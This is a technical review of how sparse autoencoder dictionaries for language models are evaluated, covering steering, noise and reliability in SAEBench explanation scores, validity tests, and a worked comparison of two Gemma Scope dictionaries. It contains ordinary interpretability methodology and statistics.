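When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score and chose latents only by how well each detected a tag, the latents still steered well. This seems to contradict the AxBench result that better detection doesn't help. The difference is probably due to the kind of concept. In a post about baseball, both the words already written and the words still to come are about baseball, so a latent that detects the topic can also promote it. This is less true of a single word such as "primary", which is usually followed by a different word. The F1 score also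 counts missed cases, which the explanation score hardly does. A measure of detection may therefore predict steering reasonably well if it tests for broad topics and for coverage.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that dictionaries with a higher L0 steered about as well as very sparse ones, and they contrast this with Wang's results. The two findings are compatible, because Wang's subgroups show only that the explanation score predicts steering best at a low L0. Denser dictionaries could still contain good latents, and a search for the 50 best pairs can succeed even if the average latent is poor.

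### One latent, different effects

All these methods assume that a latent pushes the model in a consistent direction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on three of the SAEBench dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka, each with 65k latents). They deleted the same latent in up to 64 different contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. If $\Delta_i$ is the list of changes in context $i$, and there are $n$ contexts, the average similarity between them is

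$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A value near 1 means that deleting the latent always has the same kind of effect. The deletion always changes the activation along the latent's decoder direction, but later layers process that change together with the rest of the text, so the final effect can differ.

The RAVEL test had selected one group of latents for changing a city's country. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had effects that shared a single direction. The effects of 14% of the ReLU latents, 36% of the TopK latents and 30% of the Matryoshka latents varied within a few directions, and most of the rest showed no clear pattern.

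Latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, were even less consistent. Only 3 of 239 had effects in a single direction, but the model can still depend heavily on such latents. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and the model must find the right label for a new list. Deleting nine TopK latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while deleting nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. A latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another promotes different words each time, so a precise description of when it fires can't specify one concept to steer towards.

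Hoang and colleagues conclude that simple steering directions are the exception, but their test is stricter than AxBench. A latent for Spain might promote "Madrid" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. That would count as two directions in their test, but as successful steering for a judge who reads the text. Deleting a latent where it is active also differs from adding a large amount of it where it isn't.

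Other recent work tries to predict how latents steer from their decoder directions. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a latent whose direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary needs a much smaller push to change the model's behaviour than an isolated one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest activation statistics for a behaviour are often not the best ones to steer with, and that latents pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well. Researchers can compute these similarities from the weights before generating any text, so they could be a faster guide to steering than Wang's test, which takes 15 to 23 hours per dictionary.

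## How much of a score difference is noise

In Wang and colleagues' steering experiments, the explanation score correlated only weakly with the steering score (tau = 0.30). Noise in either score lowers the correlation, so part of the disagreement may be measurement error. Two audits from 2026 help estimate how much. Chanin reran SAEBench on unchanged dictionaries and on dictionaries at many stages of training. Van der Ben and colleagues varied details of the explanation test, such as the text corpus and the explainer.

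### Rerunning the tests on an unchanged dictionary

Chanin ran each measure five times with different random seeds on the 65k Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary stayed the same, so all the spread is noise:

| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
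| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The audit also gives the noise as a percentage of the mean. For the explanation score this is only 0.5%, which understates the noise because the score's usable scale starts at about 0.71 instead of 0. Measured from 0.71, the noise is about 3% of the dictionary's score. The percentage exaggerates the noise for TPP with 10 deletions. It is 39% because the mean is only 0.025, but the absolute noise is 0.010, about the same as for single-latent probing.

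The noise in the explanation score comes mainly from the random choice of 1,000 latents and the varying outputs of the language models that write and test the descriptions. To separate these sources, Chanin repeated the runs with the same 1,000 latents each time. The standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002 on the 65k dictionary but stayed at 0.003 on the 16k one. Fixing the latents removed about half of the variance on average across four public dictionaries, but this is a rough estimate because each dictionary had only five runs.

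Sampling fewer latents makes the score noisier. If the errors on different latents are independent, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so it should be about 0.009 for a run with 200 latents. In the reduced evaluation that Chanin used for his shuffled and random dictionaries, the standard deviation was between 0.005 and 0.012. For the 100 latents per dictionary in the steering experiments, the same rule gives about 0.013.

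### Where the threshold of 0.016 comes from

Suppose a researcher scores two dictionaries once each. If a single run has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the two scores has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If the dictionaries have equal true scores, the difference will be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\sigma$, 95% of the time. Using this threshold assumes that the researcher knows $\sigma$ exactly.

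But Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs, and five runs can easily underestimate the noise. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s \approx 0.016$$

The threshold reduces false alarms but also excludes some real differences. If the true gap is 0.016, the difference between two single runs will exceed the threshold only about half of the time. The true gap has to be about 0.020 for the difference to exceed it 80% of the time. The 16k and 65k Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer average 0.820 and 0.839 over five runs. Comparing single runs would sometimes miss this 0.019 gap, even though one dictionary is four times as wide as the other.

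More runs help. With $S$ runs per dictionary, the formula becomes

$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

Chanin's paper gives multipliers of roughly 1.6 for three runs and 1.0 for five, but these leave out the factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The formula itself gives higher thresholds:

| Runs per dictionary | Multiplier in the paper | Multiplier from the formula | Threshold for the explanation score |
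|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.46 | 0.006 |

With two runs per dictionary, the multiplier is 4.30, higher than with one run each, because the formula estimates the noise from the new runs alone and two runs per dictionary are too few to estimate it well. Keeping the earlier five-run estimate gives a multiplier of 2.78 and a threshold of 0.011.

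The noise varies by a factor of up to two between dictionaries, so the 0.016 threshold is a rule of thumb. It also covers only the noise from rerunning the test. Retraining the same architecture with another random seed produces a different dictionary, whose true score may differ. A gap above 0.016 is therefore good evidence that one dictionary scores higher than another, but not that its architecture is better.

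### Telling four different dictionaries apart

A noisy measure can still be useful if the real differences are large. To compare the noise with these differences, Chanin scored his four BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, which also differ in L0, at 28 points during training. The explanation score rose throughout, but it separated the four dictionaries less clearly than most other measures did.

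The signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread between the four dictionaries' average scores by the spread of each dictionary's scores around a smooth curve through its checkpoints:

| Measure | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents deleted | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Explanation score | 1.8 |

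Chanin describes picking a winner from one checkpoint as roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or lower. That seems too pessimistic. If the real differences and the noise both follow normal distributions, a measure with ratio $R$ puts a random pair of dictionaries in the right order with probability

$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{R}$$

This gives an 84% chance of ordering a random pair correctly for the explanation score, 95% for a ratio of 6 and 98% for reconstruction error. A ratio of 1 still gives 75%. Picking the best of four is harder because the top two may be close together.

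Averaging scores over several checkpoints is an easy way to reduce the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 language model benchmarks, found that this consistently improved evaluations, and that benchmarks with higher signal-to-noise ratios led to more reliable decisions. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, averaging four of them would double the explanation score's signal-to-noise ratio to 3.6 and raise the 84% to 91%.

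These ratios don't separate the effects of architecture and L0 from the effect of the training seed, because each of the four dictionaries comes from a single training run.

### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Researchers more often compare small variations on one design. For this case, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many group sizes the program drew at random in each training step, from one to four. He trained each variant from three seeds and scored it at nine checkpoints after a warm-up. He then split the variance of each measure into three parts:

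| Measure | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Explanation score | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Noise alone can also produce a share above zero. In Chanin's simulations of pure noise, the share exceeded 10% about 2% of the time and 20% less than 0.1% of the time, so he treats the explanation score's share of 16% as weak evidence of a real difference between the variants.

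The other 84% is not all noise, because the checkpoint share includes real improvement during training, which doesn't matter to someone comparing finished dictionaries. A fairer test is whether the score ranks the variants in the same order when they are trained from other seeds. For the explanation score, the average Spearman's rho between seeds was 0.67, the same as for single-latent sae-probes and well above RAVEL's 0.20. Unrelated rankings of four variants from three seeds would agree this well about one time in twenty. The explanation score may therefore reflect a real difference between the variants, but one run is not enough to choose a variant safely.

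Single-latent sparse probing did much worse. Its ranking depended almost entirely on the training seed, and each of the three seeds produced a different winner.

Noise also affects how well the measures agree with one another. They agreed much more on the four quite different dictionaries (mean rho 0.44) than on the Matryoshka variants (0.08). Both averages leave out measures with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. Many of the 30 measures used for the 0.44 average are the same test with different settings, such as SCR with 2, 5 or 10 deletions, so agreement between distinct tests may be lower. Among the variants, sparse probing with one latent even correlated negatively with sparse probing with ten (rho −0.4).

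Across all 34 scores that Chanin examined on these variants, the median rho between training seeds was only 0.10. Because a typical measure was so inconsistent between seeds, the 0.08 doesn't show that the measures capture unrelated qualities.

### Measures tested against known features

Low noise doesn't make a measure valid. Chanin tested validity using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 dictionaries with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures and seven values of L0. He measured each dictionary's true quality by pairing its latents with features and averaging the cosine similarities between their directions.

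The next table gives Spearman's rho between each measure and true quality, for concepts that the dictionaries had room to represent:

| Measure | Small setting | Medium setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 deletions) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 deletions) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

TPP failed in several ways. With 10 deletions, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, it was unrelated to true quality. With 50 or more, the scores of all four real dictionaries fell as training progressed, which would mean training makes a dictionary worse. TPP also tracked true quality more closely when the test concepts were features the dictionaries had no room for, so it probably measures something other than how well a dictionary isolates its own concepts.

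The evidence on SCR is more mixed. With 10 deletions, its rho of 0.65 is close to that of single-latent probing. But it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and the scores of both real BatchTopK dictionaries fell during training. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fired, rho ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though he trained only five dictionaries for each change. He recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, so it is hard to know how much Matryoshka's large lead on SCR in SAEBench tells us about its quality.

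The explanation score could not be computed in this test because there was no text to describe. RAVEL could not be computed either, because it needs a real language model to edit. Nobody has therefore shown that a higher explanation score means a dictionary has found more of the true features.

It still might. Sparse probing ignores the decoder too, yet it tracked the quality of the decoder directions quite well.

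### Changing the details of the explanation test

Chanin's reruns kept the corpus, the prompts and the language models fixed. Different papers rarely use the same ones, so van der Ben and colleagues changed them one at a time. They used BatchTopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model from Switzerland, and aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment. The changes were:

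- four corpora: the Pile (a mixed text collection on which the dictionaries were trained), general web text, Wikipedia and GitHub code
- five random draws of ten passages from each latent's 100 strongest
- two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini
- three paraphrases of each description

For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents:

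$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the test changes, and 0 means that a latent's score under one version says nothing about its score under another. The team calls values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.75 good. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

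| Change | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Passages drawn | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection, the method most similar to the SAEBench score, was the most stable overall. It was reliable when the explainer or the wording changed, but not when the passages did. Low reliability across corpora is partly reasonable, because a latent may have a clear role in code and a vague one in Wikipedia articles. That reason doesn't apply when the new passages come from the same corpus.

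For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that the descriptions agree would not have revealed this variation.

The low ICCs for detection also reflect how little the latents differed. The judge sorted ten activating and ten random passages, so each mistake lowered the score by 0.05. In the experiment with different draws, the standard deviation across latents was also only about 0.05, and the average scores were about 0.60 to 0.63, not far above chance (0.5). The published detection prompt may have contributed, because it asks the judge about "mislabeled" tokens although the passages contain no marked tokens. A test that separated the latents better could have a higher ICC with the same amount of noise.

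### The share due to architecture

The team also compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard ReLU dictionaries, and split the variance between architecture and the four changes to the test. Architecture accounted for 0–3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. In the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B, architecture accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%. For detection on Pythia-160M, architecture accounted for 1% and the corpus for 60%.

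Even the 15% may not come from architecture. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.70 on detection and the other two averaged 0.62. But the same BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.70 in the experiment on wording and 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, though both used Gemini Flash as the explainer and the Pile as the corpus. Some other detail of the procedure can therefore produce a gap of the same size with the same dictionary.

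Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that score differences between papers may reflect the test rather than the architectures, and this conclusion is well supported. The problem is smaller within one paper that uses the same corpus, prompts and models for every dictionary, because a change that raises all the scores equally does not affect the ranking. The corpus could still affect the ranking if it suits some architectures better than others.

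### Steady averages, unsteady latents

The results are discouraging for the many people who use explanation scores to pick out individual latents. The team listed the ten best latents under each version of the test and compared the lists. With a new draw of passages, two lists based on detection shared fewer than one latent on average, for both language models. With a different explainer, they shared about one on Pythia-160M and three on Apertus-8B. With paraphrasing, they shared about nine. Ties probably make this worse, since a score that moves in steps of 0.05 gives many latents the same value, so small changes decide which of them make the list.

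These results seem to conflict with Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004, but that figure describes an average over 1,000 latents. His runs with fixed latents had a typical standard deviation of about 0.0025. If the errors on different latents are independent, the noise in one latent's score is

$$0.0025 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.08$$

Repeating the test typically changes a single latent's score by about one window out of 14. That is enough to reorder the best latents completely, but the errors nearly cancel in the average across latents.

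Architecture can also account for a tiny share of the variance and still have a detectable effect, because averaging over many latents reduces the noise. Suppose the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 0.10, and architecture accounts for 1% of the variance. The architectures' true averages then have a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise in an average over 1,000 latents is 0.10/√1000, or about 0.003, so differences too small to see in single latents would be visible in the averages.

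Errors that affect all latents together don't cancel in the average. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Independent errors across more than 200 latents could not produce such a range, so something about each draw must have shifted most latents' scores in the same direction. The threshold of 0.016 applies to the SAEBench test with fixed settings, and a version based on simulation would need its own threshold.

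Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws before interpreting the scores. An ICC below 0.5, or lists of top latents that overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance, would be a warning. They also ask papers to report the corpus, how passages were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Their check suits someone selecting latents. It can be too strict for someone comparing dictionaries, because detection failed the check under new draws even though its averages barely changed. Repeating the whole evaluation and measuring how much the average changes is a direct check for comparing dictionaries.

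### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose two measures have a true correlation $r_{\text{true}}$ across a set of dictionaries. Random errors in either one blur the relationship, an effect called attenuation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}, \qquad R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The reliability of each measure, $R_x$ or $R_y$, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between dictionaries. The same amount of noise lowers reliability more when the dictionaries are similar, because there is less real variance.

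Take an invented example in which the explanation score has the noise that Chanin measured and a true correlation of 0.60 with a steering score:

| | Varied dictionaries | Similar dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Real spread of explanation scores | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Noise in explanation scores | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Reliability of explanation score | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of steering score | 0.90 | 0.50 |
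| True correlation | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Observed correlation | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Pairs in the same order | 69% | 60% |

The last row assumes normal distributions. Without noise, 70% of pairs in both groups would be in the same order. A researcher who looked only at the observed correlations might conclude that the explanation score stops working for similar dictionaries, although the true relationship is the same in both groups.

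Noise may explain why tau in the steering experiments was 0.30 overall but only 0.17 among dictionaries with matched L0. Dictionaries with matched L0 probably differ less from each other, so noise would weaken the correlation more. The drop could also have occurred because L0 affects both scores, and matching removes that effect.

For normally distributed scores, those two values of tau correspond to ordinary correlations of 0.45 and 0.26. The noise in an explanation score averaged over 100 latents is about 0.013. Suppose the real spread of these scores is 0.03 across all the dictionaries, the steering score has a reliability of 0.7, and matching L0 halves the real spread of both scores. Matching L0 then lowers the reliability from 0.85 to 0.58 for the explanation score and from 0.70 to 0.37 for steering. Correcting for attenuation gives a true correlation of about 0.58 overall and 0.57 with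 matched L0, so noise alone could account for the drop. These spreads and the steering reliability are guesses, since nobody has published repeated steering scores for the same dictionaries. The calculation shows only that the drop in tau to 0.17 is weak evidence that L0 caused the agreement.

Under the same assumptions, the dictionary whose features are better explained would truly steer better in about 70% of pairs, up from the observed 65%, which is still a loose relationship.

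The correction may also be too large, because it assumes the errors in the two scores are independent. In the steering experiments, both scores used the same latents and descriptions, so some errors would raise the observed correlation rather than lower it.

Noise matters less for varied dictionaries. A signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a reliability of 0.76, and a ratio of 6, typical of sae-probes, corresponds to 0.97. If the true values behind these two measures were perfectly correlated, single checkpoints of Chanin's four different dictionaries should still show a correlation of about 0.86. A much lower correlation in a large set of equally varied dictionaries would mean that the measures capture different things and that more reruns would not make them agree.

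## Choosing between two dictionaries: a worked comparison

Most people who use dictionaries download them instead of training them, often choosing between several versions for the same layer of the same model. Chanin's reruns cover two such versions, the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The wider one has the higher explanation score, but it is not the better choice for every purpose.

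### The gaps and their noise

Chanin ran each measure five times on each dictionary. The last column gives the smallest reliable gap between two five-run averages, calculated from the noise in both dictionaries' scores.

| Measure | 16k | 65k | Gap | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.820 | 0.839 | +0.019 | 0.005 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | +0.010 | 0.003 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | −0.034 | 0.010 |
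| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.806 | 0.800 | −0.006 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.287 | 0.174 | −0.113 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 100 latents deleted | 0.347 | 0.364 | +0.017 | 0.027 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.037 | 0.025 | −0.012 | 0.019 |

The wider dictionary does better on the explanation score and RAVEL, while the narrower one does better on sparse probing and SCR with 10 deletions. All four gaps are much larger than the noise. If there were only one run per dictionary, the probing gap of 0.034 would be just below Chanin's threshold of 0.035.

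The explanation gap is small in practice. The judge sorts about one more window correctly for every four latents.

The probing gap is larger than it looks because the best single entry of the activation already reaches 0.65, according to Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page. The narrower dictionary improves on that by about 0.11 and the wider one by 0.07, which is about a third less. The wider dictionary shows no such loss on the 113 datasets of sae-probes, so the loss may be specific to the concepts in SAEBench's five datasets or to the way SAEBench fits its probes.

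The SCR gap depends on the number of deletions. Deleting 10 latents from the narrower dictionary gives an SCR score of 0.287. The wider one scores 0.263 with 20 deletions and 0.349 with 50, so it needs roughly 25 deletions to match. Feature splitting would produce this pattern, because a wide dictionary spreads a concept over more latents. However, Chanin advises against using SCR at all, so this is only supporting evidence.

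### Are the two dictionaries matched?

The two dictionaries have similar average L0 values, 82 for the 16k dictionary and 72 for the 65k one, according to their configuration names on Neuronpedia. Chanin gives 124.7 for the 16k dictionary, probably because he measured it on different text or counted different tokens. Anyone matching L0 should therefore measure both dictionaries on the same text instead of combining figures from two sources.

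Even at equal L0, the latents of a wider dictionary fire less often. Here the average latent fires on 0.50% of tokens in the 16k dictionary and 0.11% in the 65k one, which affects the explanation test. If firings were independent, about 1.0 of the ten random windows would contain a firing in the first case and 0.23 in the second. These windows are probably harder to judge than silent ones, because many of the firings are weak. Suppose the judge is right on 98% of the silent windows and 65% of the random windows with a firing. The extra hard windows would then cost the 16k dictionary

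$$\frac{0.77 \times (0.98 - 0.65)}{14} \approx 0.018$$

That is nearly all of the 0.019 gap. The two accuracies are guesses, and clustered firings would make the effect smaller. Still, the wider dictionary could score higher without having clearer latents. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for windows with and without a firing would show how much of the gap comes from the test.

The 65k dictionaries were also trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for the 16k ones, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* model card. Longer training raised both explanation and probing scores in Chanin's dictionaries, so it might account for part of the wider dictionary's explanation score but not its worse probing.

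These mismatches matter most for studying the effect of width. A reader who only wants to decide which of the two dictionaries to download for probing can use the measured scores as they are.

### Which one to use

For reading latents, the 65k dictionary has a slightly better explanation score, but the difference may not be real. The level of detail is a better basis for choosing. The wider dictionary should have more specific latents because of feature splitting, but they probably also fail to fire on more of the text that fits their descriptions, since absorption and sensitivity both get worse with width in Gemma Scope.

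The 16k dictionary is the safer default for detecting a known concept with one latent. But this result depends on the datasets, so a researcher with labelled examples should test both dictionaries on that concept, which takes minutes.

For editing, the 65k dictionary is slightly better at changing one fact about an entity, as in RAVEL, while the 16k dictionary is probably better for removing a concept by deleting a handful of latents. None of these measures tests steering, and the explanation score predicts steering performance too weakly for a gap of 0.019 to show which dictionary is better for it.

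### A procedure for other comparisons

The same steps work for most pairs of dictionaries:

1. Choose the measure that will decide before looking at any scores. Here, reliable gaps point in both directions, so a researcher who looked first could justify either dictionary.
2. Match width and L0, or sweep both. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository has 65k dictionaries for this layer with an L0 of 21, 38, 72, 141 and 297. To estimate a score at an L0 of 82, interpolate between 72 and 141 on a logarithmic scale, giving the first about 81% of the weight.
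3. Score both dictionaries with the same explainer, judge, corpus, mix of windows and number of latents. Run each test several times.
4. Include a random dictionary with the same L0 and a copy of each real dictionary with its decoder shuffled.
5. Add a measure that uses the decoder and one that is close to the intended use. For someone who plans to edit facts, RAVEL covers both.
6. Report the spread over latents as well as the mean, for example the shares that score above 0.9 and below 0.75.

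Repeating the explanation test is cheap. Chanin spent about $30 on language model fees for at least 20 runs, or at most about $1.50 each.

In step 3, each run should draw new latents. Reusing the same 1,000 makes the scores look steadier, but it hides how much they depend on which latents were drawn. Chanin's fixed set for the 16k dictionary averaged 0.829, compared with 0.820 for changing sets. The SAEBench team's published score for this dictionary is 0.828. That run and Chanin's fixed set both used random seed 42, so they probably tested the same latents, which score slightly above average. Someone who compared the published 0.828 with a new run on the 65k dictionary would expect a gap of only 0.011, which is below the single-run threshold.

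The random dictionary gives a realistic floor, which can be surprisingly high. Chanin warns that a casual reader might mistake it for a weak but meaningful dictionary based on its sparse probing results. The shuffled copy shows whether the measure added in step 5 depends on the decoder.

Chanin recommends RAVEL's combined score and advises against using its cause and isolation scores separately. On the 65k dictionary, those two scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 between runs, but the standard deviation of their average is 0.001. The variations nearly cancel, probably because a run that edits more strongly scores higher on cause and lower on isolation by about the same amount. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma-2-2B, so users of other models need a substitute, such as prediction loss or a small editing test of their own. Chanin's recommended defaults also include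 the reconstruction measures, both kinds of probing, and the explanation score with 1,000 latents.

### What the explanation score is still good for

The score works well for rejecting dictionaries whose latents fire without a pattern. Chanin's random dictionary scored below the trained one by roughly ten times the noise in a single run. A low score is therefore a good reason to look for a fault in training, but the decoder can still be faulty when the score is high.

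The test can also show whether a dictionary is easier to understand than simpler units, such as neurons or principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). A principal component has a nonzero value on almost every token. If the test counted every positive value as a firing, nearly every window would activate the component, and a judge that marked all 14 windows would score close to 1. The comparison is much fairer if each component has a threshold that makes it fire about as often as the average latent.

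The score is most directly useful for checking descriptions that people will read. For this purpose the description is the product, so testing it makes sense even if it reveals little about the dictionary. But 14 windows are too few to test one latent. If a description is right 90% of the time, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{14}} \approx 0.08$$

With 100 windows it falls to 0.03. A researcher who plans to rely on twenty latents can feasibly run the larger test, and should include some windows chosen because they contain the described concept, to catch missed cases.

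### Scores without written descriptions

A poor explanation score can come from a confusing latent or from a poor description of a clear one. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI avoid this ambiguity with two tests that don't use descriptions.

In intruder detection, the judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent at similar strengths, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. The judge must find the intruder, so guessing scores 20%. The activating tokens are highlighted in the other four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out.

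Example embedding replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a vector. Let $q$ be the vector of a new activating passage. The test calculates

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,\cos(q, e^+) - \text{mean}\,\cos(q, e^-)$$

where $e^+$ are the vectors of other activating passages and $e^-$ those of non-activating ones. A positive value means that the new passage is closer to its own group. Doing the same for non-activating passages gives an AUC for the latent.

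The two researchers took the intruder test themselves on 105 latents from dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They averaged 64%, and 78% on the strongest activations. They then compared their accuracy on each latent with its automated scores:

| Automated score | Correlation with human accuracy | Needs a description |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 | No |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | Yes |
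| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 | No |
| Detection | 0.48 | Yes |

With 105 latents, the first three are indistinguishable, but detection is clearly lower (its 95% interval is about 0.32 to 0.61). This is a concern for the SAEBench score, which is a form of detection. Dropping the description can't explain the better agreement, because fuzzing uses a description and does just as well. The first three all highlight tokens, as the human test did, and detection doesn't, so the format may explain much of the difference.

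The choice of judge also matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human accuracies, compared with 0.52 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

Example embedding also depends indirectly on descriptions. Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the embedding model on about 300 latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so descriptions influenced what it learned. Without fine-tuning, the method's correlation with human accuracy was only 0.42.

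These results seem to conflict with those of van der Ben and colleagues, who found detection the most stable method and fuzzing unreliable. Noise limits how strongly a score can correlate with another measure. By the attenuation formula, a correlation of 0.77 requires a reliability of at least 0.77², or 0.59, but the reliability of van der Ben's fuzzing scores was only 0.35 and 0.16 when the passages changed. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per latent, compared with ten passages in the other study, so fuzzing may need a larger test to be reliable.

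The new tests share the explanation score's main limitation for choosing between dictionaries. They depend only on when latents fire, so shuffling the decoder wouldn't change their scores. Missed cases should be rare among the intruders too, since the test doesn't look for passages that resemble the latent's examples. The comparison with humans is between individual latents, so it doesn't show that the average intruder score ranks dictionaries well. The tests are most useful for finding clear latents with bad descriptions, which have a high intruder score and a low explanation score.

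### A reporting checklist, applied

The reporting checklist from van der Ben and colleagues is useful for choosing both latents and dictionaries, but it leaves out several details that affect a comparison of dictionaries. The next table applies it, with four additions, to the explanation score on Neuronpedia's page for the 16k dictionary:

| Detail | In the checklist | On the page |
|---|---|---|
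| Corpus | Yes | The Pile, 2 million tokens |
| How passages were chosen | Yes | 10 strongest, 5 weighted |
| Number of draws | Yes | One seed |
| Explainer | Yes | Not listed |
| A measure of stability | Yes | Not listed |
| Judge | No | Not listed |
| Mix of test windows | No | 10 random, 2 strongest, 2 weighted |
| Number of latents scored | No | 1,000 |
| Width and L0 | No | 16,384 and 80 |

The judge is the most surprising omission from the checklist. Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge throughout and say they didn't test its effect. Intruder accuracy depended heavily on the judge, so papers should name it along with the explainer.

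### What Gemma Scope 2 used

Google's follow-up release, *Gemma Scope 2*, covers five sizes of Gemma 3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) evaluate its dictionaries on L0, prediction loss, unexplained variance, how often latents fire, and an explanation score similar to detection. They note that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of dictionary quality, and they report no probing, absorption or RAVEL scores.

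In the dictionaries that Gemma Scope 2 plots, greater width and higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on the explanation score, so the score was little help in choosing either setting. In SAEBench, by contrast, wider dictionaries tended to score higher. One possible reason is that the Gemma Scope 2 test uses passages on which the latent is known not to fire, whereas SAEBench's random windows can contain a firing. The training method also differs, since an extra penalty can remove all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

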